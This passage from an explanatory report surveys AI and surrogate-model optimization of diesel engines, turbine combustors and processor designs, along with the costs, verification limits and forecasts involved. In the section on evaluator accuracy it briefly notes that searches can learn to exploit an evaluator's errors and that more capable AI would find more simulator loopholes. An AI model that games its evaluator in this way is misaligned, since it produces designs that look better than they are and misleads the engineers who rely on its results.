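where fuel use is in grams per kilowatt-hour. A design that stays within all the limits has no penalties, so the original engine, at 156.53 grams, scores 102.2. Exceeding the limit for nitrogen oxides by 10% costs 10 points, and exceeding the pressure limit by just 1% costs 100.

The lowest fuel use among the 2,048 random designs was 153.3 grams, which would score 104.4 without penalties. But the best score in the set was 103.2, so the most efficient design must have broken at least one limit and lost points for it.

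The surrogates predicted that the winning design would use 2.0% less fuel than the original engine, but the full simulation gave a saving of only 1.6%. The surrogate for soot was much less accurate, predicting 0.011 grams per kilowatt-hour where the simulation gave 0.020. The design still met the soot limit of 0.0268.

For comparison, the team ran an evolutionary search that used the flow simulation directly. It took 784 simulations over about 50 days and found a saving of 1.7%. The surrogates therefore made the search faster but didn't produce a better engine.

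### Fewer simulations, but much the same engine

Argonne's later work on this engine mainly reduced the number of simulations. Most of the computing needed to simulate 2,048 random designs goes to poor ones. In *A novel machine learning-based optimization algorithm (ActivO) for accelerating simulation-driven engine design*, Owoyele and Pal (2020) started with eight random designs and used two surrogate models to choose each new batch of eight.

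ActivO uses two surrogate models to choose which designs to simulate. One is deliberately simple and smooth, so it shows which regions are generally good but not the details. ActivO picks designs in those regions that are far from any it has already simulated. The other surrogate averages several neural networks to predict the exact location of the best design. At first, ActivO uses only the simple surrogate. Once that surrogate's predictions stabilize, ActivO uses the neural networks to choose up to half of each batch.

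Owoyele, Pal and colleagues (2021), in *Application of an automated machine learning-genetic algorithm (AutoML-GA)*, started with a large batch of designs, as the original method did, but reduced it to 150 or 200. Their program also automatically tuned the settings of the machine-learning models, which a specialist would normally do by hand. It then simulated the five most promising designs, retrained the models on the results and repeated the process. With 150 designs in the first batch, the worst of ten runs with automatic tuning beat the best of ten with default settings.

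| Search method | Simulations | Fuel saving in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search without a surrogate | 784 | 1.7% |
| ML-GA (2018) | 2,048, plus a final check | 1.6% |
| ActivO (2020) | 136 in the median run | 1.9% (average of five runs) |
| AutoML-GA (2021) | Up to about 295 | 1.8% (best result) |

The four methods produced nearly the same saving, which suggests that they found close to the best engine possible with the nine numbers. The table below compares the original engine with AutoML-GA's best design.

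| Measure | Original | AutoML-GA | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injector holes | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Spray angle | 152° | 158° | 166° |
| Injection pressure (bar) | 1,600 | 1,416 | 1,800 |
| Gas pressure when the intake valve closes (bar) | 2.15 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Fuel use (grams per kilowatt-hour) | 156.5 | 153.7 | – |
| Nitrogen oxides (grams per kilowatt-hour) | 1.07 | 1.31 | 1.34 |
| Soot (grams per kilowatt-hour) | 0.0235 | 0.0140 | 0.0268 |
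| Peak pressure (bar) | 152 | 160 | 220 |

The new design uses less fuel and makes less soot than the original, but it produces 22% more nitrogen oxides. The search settled on a design close to the nitrogen oxide limit because designs further below it scored no better. An engineer who wanted a safety margin would have to give up some of the fuel saving.

The gas pressure is a more serious problem. It rose to the top of its permitted range in AutoML-GA's design and in all five ActivO runs. In a real engine, the turbocharger has to supply that pressure, which can make it harder for the engine to push out its exhaust. The simulation runs only from when the intake valve closes to when the exhaust valve opens, so it leaves out this effect, and part of the 1.8% could disappear in a complete engine.

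The simulation also leaves out friction. If the fuel contains 44 megajoules per kilogram, the original engine converts about 52.3% of the fuel's energy into work on the piston, and the new design about 53.2%. These aren't brake thermal efficiencies, so they can't be compared with Weichai's 53.09%.

Nobody appears to have built and tested the optimized engine. A fuel saving of 1.8% would raise an engine's efficiency from 46.5% to about 47.4%, a large enough difference to confirm by testing both versions on the same stand. But the simulations cover only one speed and load, so the tests would also have to show that the new injector doesn't waste fuel at other speeds and loads.

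### Piston shapes and new fuels

The shape of the piston matters because fuel sprays into a bowl in its top, where it has to mix with air quickly. Argonne and the engine maker Caterpillar simulated bowl designs, one of which reduced fuel use by nearly 1% and soot by up to 20%, according to insideHPC's *Caterpillar and Argonne Use HPC to Simulate Better Efficiency, Reduced Emissions* (2021). They also developed a simpler model that companies can run on their own computers.

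Researchers at the oil company Saudi Aramco reported larger fuel savings for a small engine that ignites gasoline by compression. They varied 13 parameters, ten of them for the piston, and tested the designs at low, medium and high load. *Study aims to optimize piston crown design for GCI engines*, from Automotive Powertrain Technology International, reports that fuel use fell by 3.8 to 4.5%. Owoyele and Pal cite another study of this engine type that found savings of up to 14.7%. Few manufacturers have spent decades refining gasoline engines of this kind, so large gains may be due more to a less refined starting design than to the search method.

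The same applies to hydrogen, the subject of some of the newest work. Menaca, Shakeel and colleagues (2026), in *CFD-Guided DoE-ML Optimization Methods in a Heavy-Duty Hydrogen Engine*, redesigned the piston and pre-chamber of a truck engine together. Combustion starts in the pre-chamber, a small cavity, and jets of flame from it ignite the rest of the mixture. The original pre-chamber had been optimized for methane, which burns much more slowly than hydrogen.

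Menaca's team described the shapes with seven numbers and simulated 96 designs, spread evenly across the possibilities. They trained several machine-learning models on the results, picked the most reliable and used it to propose further designs, which they then simulated. They also used the models to identify which dimensions mattered most, which could help engineers even if they didn't use the final design. The study's main claim is that this method is faster than an expert-guided search, not that the engine set a record.

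Other researchers save computing by mixing rough and detailed simulations. Halving the width of the cells in a flow simulation produces eight times as many cells and usually requires time steps half as long, so the simulation needs about 16 times as much computation. *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization Framework for CFD-Based Non-Premixed Burner Design* (2025) applies Bayesian optimization to an industrial burner, using a search that can explore with rough simulations and switch to detailed ones where precision matters. The burner has to handle hydrogen's hotter flame, which tends to produce more nitrogen oxides.

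### A turbine combustor tuned on a test rig

In gas turbines, engineers commonly use surrogate models to shape compressor and turbine blades, because flow simulations of blades are fairly reliable. Combustors are harder because simulations often poorly predict when a flame will go out at low power or start to pulse. Reumschüssel, von Saldern and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven optimization of a gas turbine combustor*, therefore trained their surrogates on measurements of real flames.

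The team, from the Technical University of Berlin and the manufacturer MAN Energy Solutions, worked on the MGT6000, an industrial turbine with six combustors. Each combustor has a small pilot fuel supply that keeps the main flame alight. The researchers 3D-printed a pilot injector with 61 openings in four rings and gave each opening its own valve. A computer could then test a new design by opening and closing valves, without a new part.

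There are 2⁶¹ ways to set 61 valves, or about 2 × 10¹⁸. The team simplified the problem by choosing only how many openings to use in each ring and spacing them evenly. The rings have 16, 16, 15 and 14 openings, which gives

17 × 17 × 16 × 15 = 69,360 combinations

The researchers also ruled out designs with fewer than five open injectors, because pushing the fuel through so few holes would take too much pressure. Measuring the nitrogen oxides from all 69,360 designs, at three minutes each, would have taken 145 days of continuous testing.

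They trained three surrogates instead, each under the conditions where its problem is worst:

| Problem | Time per test | Designs tested | Average error of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides at full load | 3 minutes | 76 | 4.4% |
| Flame going out at part load | 10 seconds | 600 | 4.9% |
| Pulsing flame | 20 seconds | 178 | 12.4% |

For nitrogen oxides and pulsing, the program always tested the design with the most uncertain predicted result. An ordinary Bayesian search concentrates on designs that look good. The team instead wanted surrogates that were accurate everywhere, so that engineers could decide afterward how to balance the three problems. Tests for flame extinction were so quick that the program picked 600 designs at random. All the training took about eight hours.

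The measurements showed that the goals conflicted. Opening more injectors generally increased nitrogen oxides at full load but helped the fuel burn completely at part load. In an earlier study, the group had optimized only for low nitrogen oxides. The resulting design did well on that measure, but its flame wasn't stable enough under other conditions.

These results come from tests on a component rig, which are better evidence than a simulation, but the rig ran at atmospheric pressure and the real combustor runs at about 14 times that. Nitrogen oxide emissions depend on pressure, and pulsing depends on the shape of the whole combustion chamber, which the team didn't reproduce. Reumschüssel and colleagues present the work as a demonstration of their method and leave open whether the rankings would hold in the turbine. People also chose the four rings, so the program could only select from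 patterns that engineers already considered practical.

### What engine makers and researchers say about AI

Engine makers mostly promote AI as a way to work faster. GE Aerospace's researchers have applied generative AI to a ramjet, an engine for hypersonic flight that compresses air without a spinning compressor. The headline of Moore's trade magazine report, *GE Aerospace Uses AI to Accelerate Jet Engine Design*, emphasizes speed rather than performance.

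*Can AI build a jet engine?* (MIT News, 2026) describes a 2026 competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that tested how much time AI can save. Undergraduates had four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine with the help of AI. The French engine maker Safran was one of the sponsors. The winning team successfully fired its engine. Zoltan Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, said that AI can substantially speed up this kind of engineering but that "engineering judgment remains the decisive differentiator". He also said that manufacturing, not design or analysis, still limited the speed of the work. The students were trying to build a working engine quickly, so the result is weak evidence on whether AI can improve on the best jet engines.

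### Why gains are small and slow to prove

Manufacturers have already made most of the easy improvements, so recent gains usually come from several small changes at once. Dongfeng's 2.0-liter hybrid engine, for example, reaches 45.5% efficiency with high-pressure fuel injection, recirculated exhaust, an adjustable turbocharger and low-friction coatings, according to Motor1's *This New Hybrid Engine Achieves A Breakthrough In Efficiency*. A search that improves only the injector competes with engineers who are working on all of these parts. Weichai also raised the efficiency record by 2.86 percentage points between September 2020 and April 2024, so an AI project that aimed for the 2020 record would have fallen behind before it finished.

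Hotter combustion improves efficiency, but strain on the metal and higher nitrogen oxide emissions limit how hot an engine can run. In a large gas turbine, the gas reaching the first blades is hotter than the melting point of their nickel alloy. Ceramic coatings and cooling air from the compressor protect the blades. Compressing that air takes energy, which uses up part of the gain from the hotter gas.

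GE has said it normally takes ten years of development to raise a power plant's efficiency by 1%. The records have risen somewhat faster. GE Reports gives 62.22% for the Bouchain plant in France, which opened in 2016, and GE Vernova gives 63.08% for a Japanese plant that took the record in 2018. Keadby 2 added about one more point by 2024. The Japanese figure is gross efficiency, which doesn't subtract the electricity the plant uses, so the three numbers may not be fully comparable.

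Even one percentage point of efficiency is valuable in a plant this large. Keadby 2 burns about 1,324 megawatts' worth of gas to produce 849 megawatts of electricity. At 65.18% efficiency, it would burn 1,303, saving roughly 20 megawatts' worth of gas whenever it runs at full power.

Proving such a gain takes a lot of equipment. GE fitted its turbine with about 5,000 sensors and instruments, and used another 2,000 on a rig for the compressor alone. Setting a record for a whole plant also requires building the plant first. Construction of Keadby 2 began in August 2018, the owner took it over in March 2023, and Guinness verified the record in May 2024, according to Kelsall in *Siemens’ large gas turbine breaks world record for combined cycle efficiency*. Even if an AI system had designed a better turbine in a day, confirming the gain this way could have taken more than five years.

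Durability can take as long to establish. Buyers expect a heavy truck engine to last a million kilometers or more, during which its injector holes wear and collect deposits. A design that saves fuel only when all ten holes are clean may lose its advantage after a year on the road. Changing a single blade in an aircraft engine may also require repeating some of the engine's certification tests.

### Room for new shapes and new cycles

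Small gains in existing engines don't show that engines in general are near their limit. The Otto formula applies to only one cycle, and most optimization studies adjust only a few dimensions of an existing design. 3D printing allows shapes that older methods can't make, such as the curved cooling channels in Noyron's rocket engines. A turbine blade with better cooling channels could run in hotter gas or need less cooling air.

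Changing the type of engine can bring larger gains. A jet engine produces thrust by speeding up air, and the share of its mechanical work that moves the aircraft forward is approximately

η = 2 / (1 + exhaust speed / flight speed)

An aircraft flying at 230 meters per second with an exhaust speed of 330 meters per second has a propulsive efficiency of 82%. A larger fan that moves more air at a lower exhaust speed of 280 meters per second raises this to 90%. This relative improvement of nearly 10% is far more than anyone could expect from reshaping a combustor, though in practice the larger fan's weight and drag would offset some of the gain.

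CFM International, a joint venture of GE Aerospace and Safran, is developing the Open Fan, an engine with no casing around its large blades. The company has started making parts for a ground demonstrator after a preliminary design review, according to Aviation Week's *CFM's Open Fan Passes Preliminary Design Review Milestone*. The Seattle Times' *Futuristic design or stability?* (2026) reports that engine makers disagree about whether the next generation of airliners should use a new design like this or a more proven one.

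Power plants can also avoid the limits of turbines by using fuel cells, which turn most of the fuel's energy into electricity without burning it. Reverion, a German company that builds such plants, reports an electrical efficiency of 74.2% in *Reverion power plant achieves world record efficiency* (2025), ten percentage points above Keadby 2. Its plants are far smaller than Keadby 2, so they suit different uses.

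People chose the Open Fan's architecture and Reverion's fuel cells. Argonne's search could not have produced either, because every design in it was a Cummins truck engine with the same piston and different values for nine parameters. An AI system that can write and change a whole design, as Frostbite's agents did, can explore a wider range of designs. But Frostbite's agents could test ideas on a fast model of the chip, whereas no comparable model can predict a new engine's combustion, cooling and wear together.

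## What a record-beating complete design would require

An AI system needs six things to attempt a record-beating design: an accurate evaluator, enough evaluations, freedom to change the architecture, a complete statement of what the design must do, data from factories and test stands, and, for a processor, software that runs on it. Without an evaluator that accurately predicts how an engine will burn fuel, cool and wear, for example, the system can't tell which of its own engine designs is best. More capable AI could supply some of the six by itself, but others depend on money, time and companies that keep their data private.

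### An evaluator accurate enough to search with

Testing more candidates can't fully make up for a poor evaluator. Suppose the true quality of the possible designs follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the evaluator's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality. If a search tries n random designs and keeps the highest scorer, that design will on average be better than a typical one by

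ρ × σ × e(n)

where e(n) is about 1.5 for ten designs, 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million. With a correlation of 0.3, a million candidates yield a design about 1.5σ better than average. Ten candidates and a perfect evaluator do just as well. Real searches learn from earlier results and so do better than random sampling, but they can also learn to exploit the evaluator's errors.

AI can already extend simulators quickly. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026), an essay from Nvidia Research, describes giving Claude papers on nine techniques for caches and branch prediction. Claude added each one to the ChampSim simulator in 10 to 20 minutes, work that might once have taken a graduate student months. But people had already published and tested all nine techniques. A simulator of something new, such as a hotter combustor, has to match measurements, and somebody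 has to build the hardware to get those measurements. A more capable AI would probably also find more of the simulator's loopholes.

### How many designs $50 million can test

Startups have made 7-nanometer chips for $50 to $75 million, including design, software and tape-out, according to SemiAnalysis. The consulting firm IBS gives a far higher estimate of $725 million for a large 2-nanometer chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Semiconductor Engineering doubts IBS's earlier estimate of $542 million for a 5-nanometer chip, because at that price only two or three such chips would be in production.

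The table shows what the lowest of these figures, $50 million, would buy at each level of testing. It assumes a processor core costs 5 cents per hour and an FPGA $2 per hour. Engine makers rarely publish test costs, so the $100,000 for a small rocket engine test is a guess.

| Test of one candidate | Cost per candidate | Candidates for $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Cache policy, short simulations of 19 programs | Up to 19 core-hours | At least 53 million |
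| Cache policy, full-length simulations | 228 core-hours | 4.4 million |
| Small processor, full layout | 29 core-hours | 34 million |
| Small processor on an FPGA | 25 minutes | 60 million |
| Gas turbine combustor, flow simulation | 96 core-hours | 10 million |
| Small rocket engine, built and fired | $100,000 | 500 |
| 7-nanometer chip, designed and manufactured | $50 million | 1 |

The cache figures are based on run times from Gupta and colleagues and an assumed 12 hours for each full-length simulation. *CLOSER-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents for hardware design, reports that the layout of PicoRV32 took 18.3 minutes on a 96-core computer. The FPGA time comes from the University of Tokyo project, and the combustor figure comes from *Generative Design of a Gas Turbine Combustor Using Invertible Neural Networks* (2026), which used a Siemens Energy computer cluster.

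Layout looks cheap here because PicoRV32 has only about 28,000 cells. *CROP* (2025), a paper on tuning layout tools with language models, notes that they often take hours or days per run on large designs. Simulating several cores also takes longer, up to four days for some sets of programs. A record-setting processor would be large and have many cores, so $50 million would pay for testing far fewer versions than the table suggests.

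Time limits the physical tests even more than money does. At LEAP 71's reported pace of one new engine every four weeks, testing 500 engines would take 38 years. Sankaralingam gives tape-out cycles of three to four months for a 12-nanometer chip and six to nine months for a 3-nanometer chip. In five years, a team could learn from at most 20 successive chips in the older process or ten in the newer one. AI could make each chip much cheaper, because most of the cost is engineering work. But the masks that a factory needs for a 7-nanometer chip cost roughly $10 million, so the budget would cover only about five chips even if the design work were free.

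Surrogate models can let a search evaluate many more designs in the same time. *A Surrogate Model for Variation-Aware Clock-Mesh Analysis and Design-Space Exploration* (2026) describes a search for better networks to distribute a chip's clock signal. The search tried 2,000 designs, each with 5,000 random manufacturing variations. The surrogate completed these 10 million evaluations in 5.5 hours on two graphics cards. A circuit simulator, at 1.1 seconds per evaluation, would have needed about 127 days. The simulator then checked the 66 best designs in under ten minutes.

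The savings can be even larger for flow simulations. In *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026), a surrogate scanned 1,001 vehicle shapes in three minutes. Full simulations of those shapes would take 8.3 million core-hours. Generating the training data took at most 310,000 core-hours, as much computing time as about 37 full simulations. But all 1,001 shapes belonged to one simple family, and the team needed a new set of simulations to search a different kind of vehicle. Surrogates are therefore most useful for exploring variations on a known design.

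Search is therefore most likely to find large gains where tests are quick and accurate, the designs vary widely, and people have explored few of them. Radio structures meet these conditions well. Cache policies are quick to simulate, but the best human ones leave little room for improvement. Complete engines have many possible designs but no quick, accurate test. In chip design, a search can try far more candidates when each needs a check that takes seconds than when each needs a layout that takes hours. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026), a case study of AI agents in chip design research, similarly predicts that agents will concentrate on problems that already have good tools and benchmarks.

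### Freedom to change the architecture

Going from a thousand candidates to a million raises e(n) by only about half, so widening the range of designs (a larger σ) can help more than generating more of them. More capable AI probably helps more with this requirement than with the others.

Sankaralingam tested whether language models can invent new mechanisms for processors. One model read the first three pages of each of 95 recent papers and extracted the problem without the solution. Another proposed five solutions to each problem, and a third compared them with the full paper. Of the 475 proposals, 232 matched the published mechanism. The third model rated 239 as different but viable and only two as flawed. A check that rejects so few proposals can't identify the best designs, and the test didn't measure how fast any proposal would run. People had also already found all the problems. Sankaralingam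 concludes that finding the right problem is now harder than solving it.

Critics of this approach expect AI to refine existing kinds of processor but miss changes as large as the move to out-of-order execution. Sankaralingam replies that people made many such changes by borrowing from other fields, and a language model has read about more fields than any architect. For example, systolic arrays, which are grids of simple units that pass data to their neighbors, came from signal processing. Frostbite's interaction nets came from mathematical logic, which fits this reply, although a startup had already suggested using them in hardware.

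More design freedom also makes evaluation harder. Simulators and power models are most reliable for designs similar to ones engineers have already measured, so a radical architecture's score is likely to be the least trustworthy.

### Goals and limits that nobody has written down

In the Harvard textbook *Architecture 2.0*, Janapa Reddi (2026) uses one request to show how much a specification can leave out. The request is for a 64-bit RISC-V subsystem for virtual and augmented reality on a mobile device, using less than 3 watts and built in a 3-nanometer-class process. It doesn't specify which programs to run, how quickly each must respond, or which compiler the design can rely on. A chip might also come in under 3 watts in a quick estimate of average power but overheat in continuous use.

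Some of the missing limits are known to engineers but unwritten. A packaging engineer may know that splitting the chip in a certain way will disrupt its power supply, and a compiler engineer may know that the software can't handle a proposed data layout. Janapa Reddi gives human architects the job of collecting and recording this knowledge for the AI. A capable AI could interview the engineers itself, so this obstacle may not last. But someone would still have to choose how much speed a buyer should give up to save a watt, because interviews can't establish that.

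Benchmarks give little evidence on this requirement. Even at its hardest level, *ArchEval v0.5* supplies the task, the programs and the final check, and it doesn't cover design projects that last for months.

### Private data and missing software

Factories share detailed data on their transistors only under confidentiality agreements, and chip companies rarely publish failed designs. An AI trained on public designs therefore gets few examples of the mistakes it needs to avoid. Janapa Reddi proposes that companies share edited records of rejected designs. For example, a company could report that a larger cache caused wiring congestion and reproduce the problem in an open process, without revealing its factory's rules.

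The startup Cognichip is trying to fill the gap with synthetic data. In Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*, its product chief, Stelios Diamantidis, says the company has more than ten million training samples, including synthetic ones. Synthetic samples can teach a model how design tools behave, but they can't reveal a physical effect that the tools leave out. Engine designers have the same problem with wear and combustion instability, and only tests on real engines can provide the missing data.

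A new chip also needs software, and AI may be able to write most of it. In the IBS estimate for a 2-nanometer chip, software is about $314 million, or 43% of the total. Sankaralingam argues that AI agents can now write much of the compiler and other low-level code, and Codex's work on Jalapeño supports this. The software requirement is easier to meet for AI accelerators, because most AI developers use frameworks that hide the hardware. A general-purpose processor has to run a much wider range of programs, including old ones whose source code its designers may not have.

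### The chess analogy

Chess programs beat the best people partly because they examine far more positions. Sankaralingam expects the same in computer architecture, where there are also far more possible designs than people can examine. Even 20 yes-or-no decisions and 30 settings with ten values each give about 10³⁶ combinations (2²⁰ × 10³⁰). A company seriously explores perhaps 50 to 100 structurally different designs per generation.

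Sankaralingam cites an opportunity he believes the whole industry missed. Chip companies kept selling one kind of chip for both processing a language model's prompt and generating the answer, although separate kinds could have delivered 1.8 to 2.5 times the throughput. This example is less convincing now that OpenAI has chosen a single kind of chip for Jalapeño and still achieved high efficiency.

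Chess differs from chip design because its rules give every finished game an exact result with very little computation. AlphaZero, the program in the essay's title, learned chess by playing about 44 million games against itself in nine hours. Sankaralingam accepts that imperfect simulation is a real problem for chips, and proposes measuring chips already in use, correcting the simulators and repeating the process. This should work well for gradual improvements but helps much less with a new architecture, because no one can measure the chip until someone has paid to manufacture it.

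The essay's proposed search would consider 10,000 candidates a week and advance one or two toward production. Language models would eliminate 9,500 of them by reasoning alone, before any numerical model estimated their performance. Agents in ArchEval and the Frostbite project predicted performance poorly without testing, so this step could easily discard the best design. The introduction also promises evidence of architectures two to three times better than human designs, but the experiments include no such comparison.

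### Markov and the Berkeley researchers

Igor Markov sees AI's value in more specific and often mundane tasks. One is designing the metal network that carries power across a chip. Engineers sometimes describe the network in ordinary language, and someone then has to turn the description into instructions for a design tool. Markov told Tom's Hardware that AI can cut this work from a couple of days to a couple of hours, though people still need to check the result. He is most optimistic about agents that supervise the design tools, for example by stopping a run that is bound to fail.

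One could object that AI already does more than this, since ArchAgent wrote new cache logic. Sagar Karandikar, who worked on ArchAgent, called the result a "first sign of life" for invention by language models. His Berkeley colleague Borivoje Nikolić sees an advantage in AI's lack of human habits. Engineers who move a design to a new manufacturing process tend to assume that the old circuit structure is still close to the best one, and AI may not make that assumption.

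Markov replies that success in five cases doesn't show that a method works in general. That is a fair criticism of results from a few circuits or test programs, but it doesn't set a lasting limit on AI. Markov also says that chip design software has always been a type of AI and that "there's no stopping" its progress. He and Sankaralingam therefore disagree mostly about how fast AI will progress and how much people will still have to specify. For the next few years, Markov's view fits the evidence better, because the well-tested gains so far have come from narrow tasks with good evaluators.

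### Verification as the bottleneck

Janapa Reddi argues that inventing designs is no longer the main difficulty, and that progress depends on how quickly a team can reject bad ones. If people can review h designs per day and independent automated checks settle a share f of the cases without them, the team can process at most

h / (1 − f)

designs per day. With five human reviews a day, that is about seven designs if f is 0.3 and 50 if f is 0.9. Generating a thousand times as many candidates doesn't change either number. The textbook offers one measurement of f, from a project that moved data-center software to a different instruction set. Automated checks settled about a third of the AI's proposed repairs, and engineers handled the rest. Janapa Reddi acknowledges that one measurement doesn't prove a general law.

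Industry surveys that Janapa Reddi cites support the emphasis on checking. They found that some processor projects have five verification engineers for every designer, and that in 2024 only 14% of chip projects succeeded on the first manufacturing run, the lowest share in two decades. Missing five wrong entries in a table inside its Pentium processor cost Intel about $475 million in 1994.

But AI can automate verification too. Diamantidis describes Cognichip's system as "self-verified", and Sankaralingam argues that machine-made designs may be easier to verify because they can combine blocks that engineers have already checked. Janapa Reddi accepts that better automated checks will speed up the work. But he insists that the checks be independent of the system that made the design, and that a person remain accountable for the decision to manufacture it.

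The need for independent checking is the stronger part of this answer, since a system that checks its own work can repeat its mistakes. Accountability determines who takes the blame for a bad chip, but it doesn't prevent an AI from designing a better one. Verification will probably become a smaller obstacle for digital circuits, where a formal proof can settle whether a circuit is correct. No proof can establish an engine's efficiency or how long its valves will last, so engine designers will still have to wait for tests.

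### Forecasts and their criteria

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of when an AI will design a chip or engine that outperforms every human-designed one. The available forecasts are about related questions.

*Hardware Intelligence Explosion by 2040?*, a thinly traded prediction market on Manifold, puts the chance at 27%. A "yes" requires computing power per dollar or per joule to improve at least 100-fold within five years (about 2.5-fold per year). AI must also do most of the intellectual work in at least one major area of chip development or production, and the better chips must speed up further AI progress. An AI-designed chip could beat every human design without meeting these conditions.

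Jeff Dean and other former Google researchers launched a company called Discovery Loop in August. FutureSearch (2026) estimates a 28% chance that the company's automated research will produce an independently recognized breakthrough in chip design or hardware engineering by the end of 2028 if hardware becomes its main applied focus by mid-2027, and a 6% chance otherwise. A new design algorithm or a single circuit block in a Google chip could qualify as a breakthrough, which is a much lower bar than a complete record-setting design. FutureSearch's forecasts come from an AI system, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes.

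Sankaralingam's April 2026 essay makes the predictions that come closest to addressing this question. It gives a 65% chance that within two years a paper will show AI taking a new architectural idea from a description of the workload to tape-out, with people setting only the goals and constraints. It also gives a 65% chance that the AI inference chips with the best performance per dollar will come from companies that use automated design, and a 55% chance that the best automated design will beat the best conventional one by at least a factor of two. Sankaralingam sets no separate deadline for the last two predictions but expects the overall argument to be settled by 2030.

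Dividing the last two numbers (0.55 / 0.65) gives about an 85% chance that automated designs, if they win at all, will win by a factor of two or more. That seems too high, because the AI gains that companies have confirmed in commercial chips are mostly below 15% and apply to individual blocks. The comparison may also be impossible by 2030, because there may be no leading chip designed without AI to serve as the baseline. Customers of the design software company Synopsys have already used its AI optimizer for more than 100 production tape-outs, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia's chips contain thousands of AI-designed circuits.
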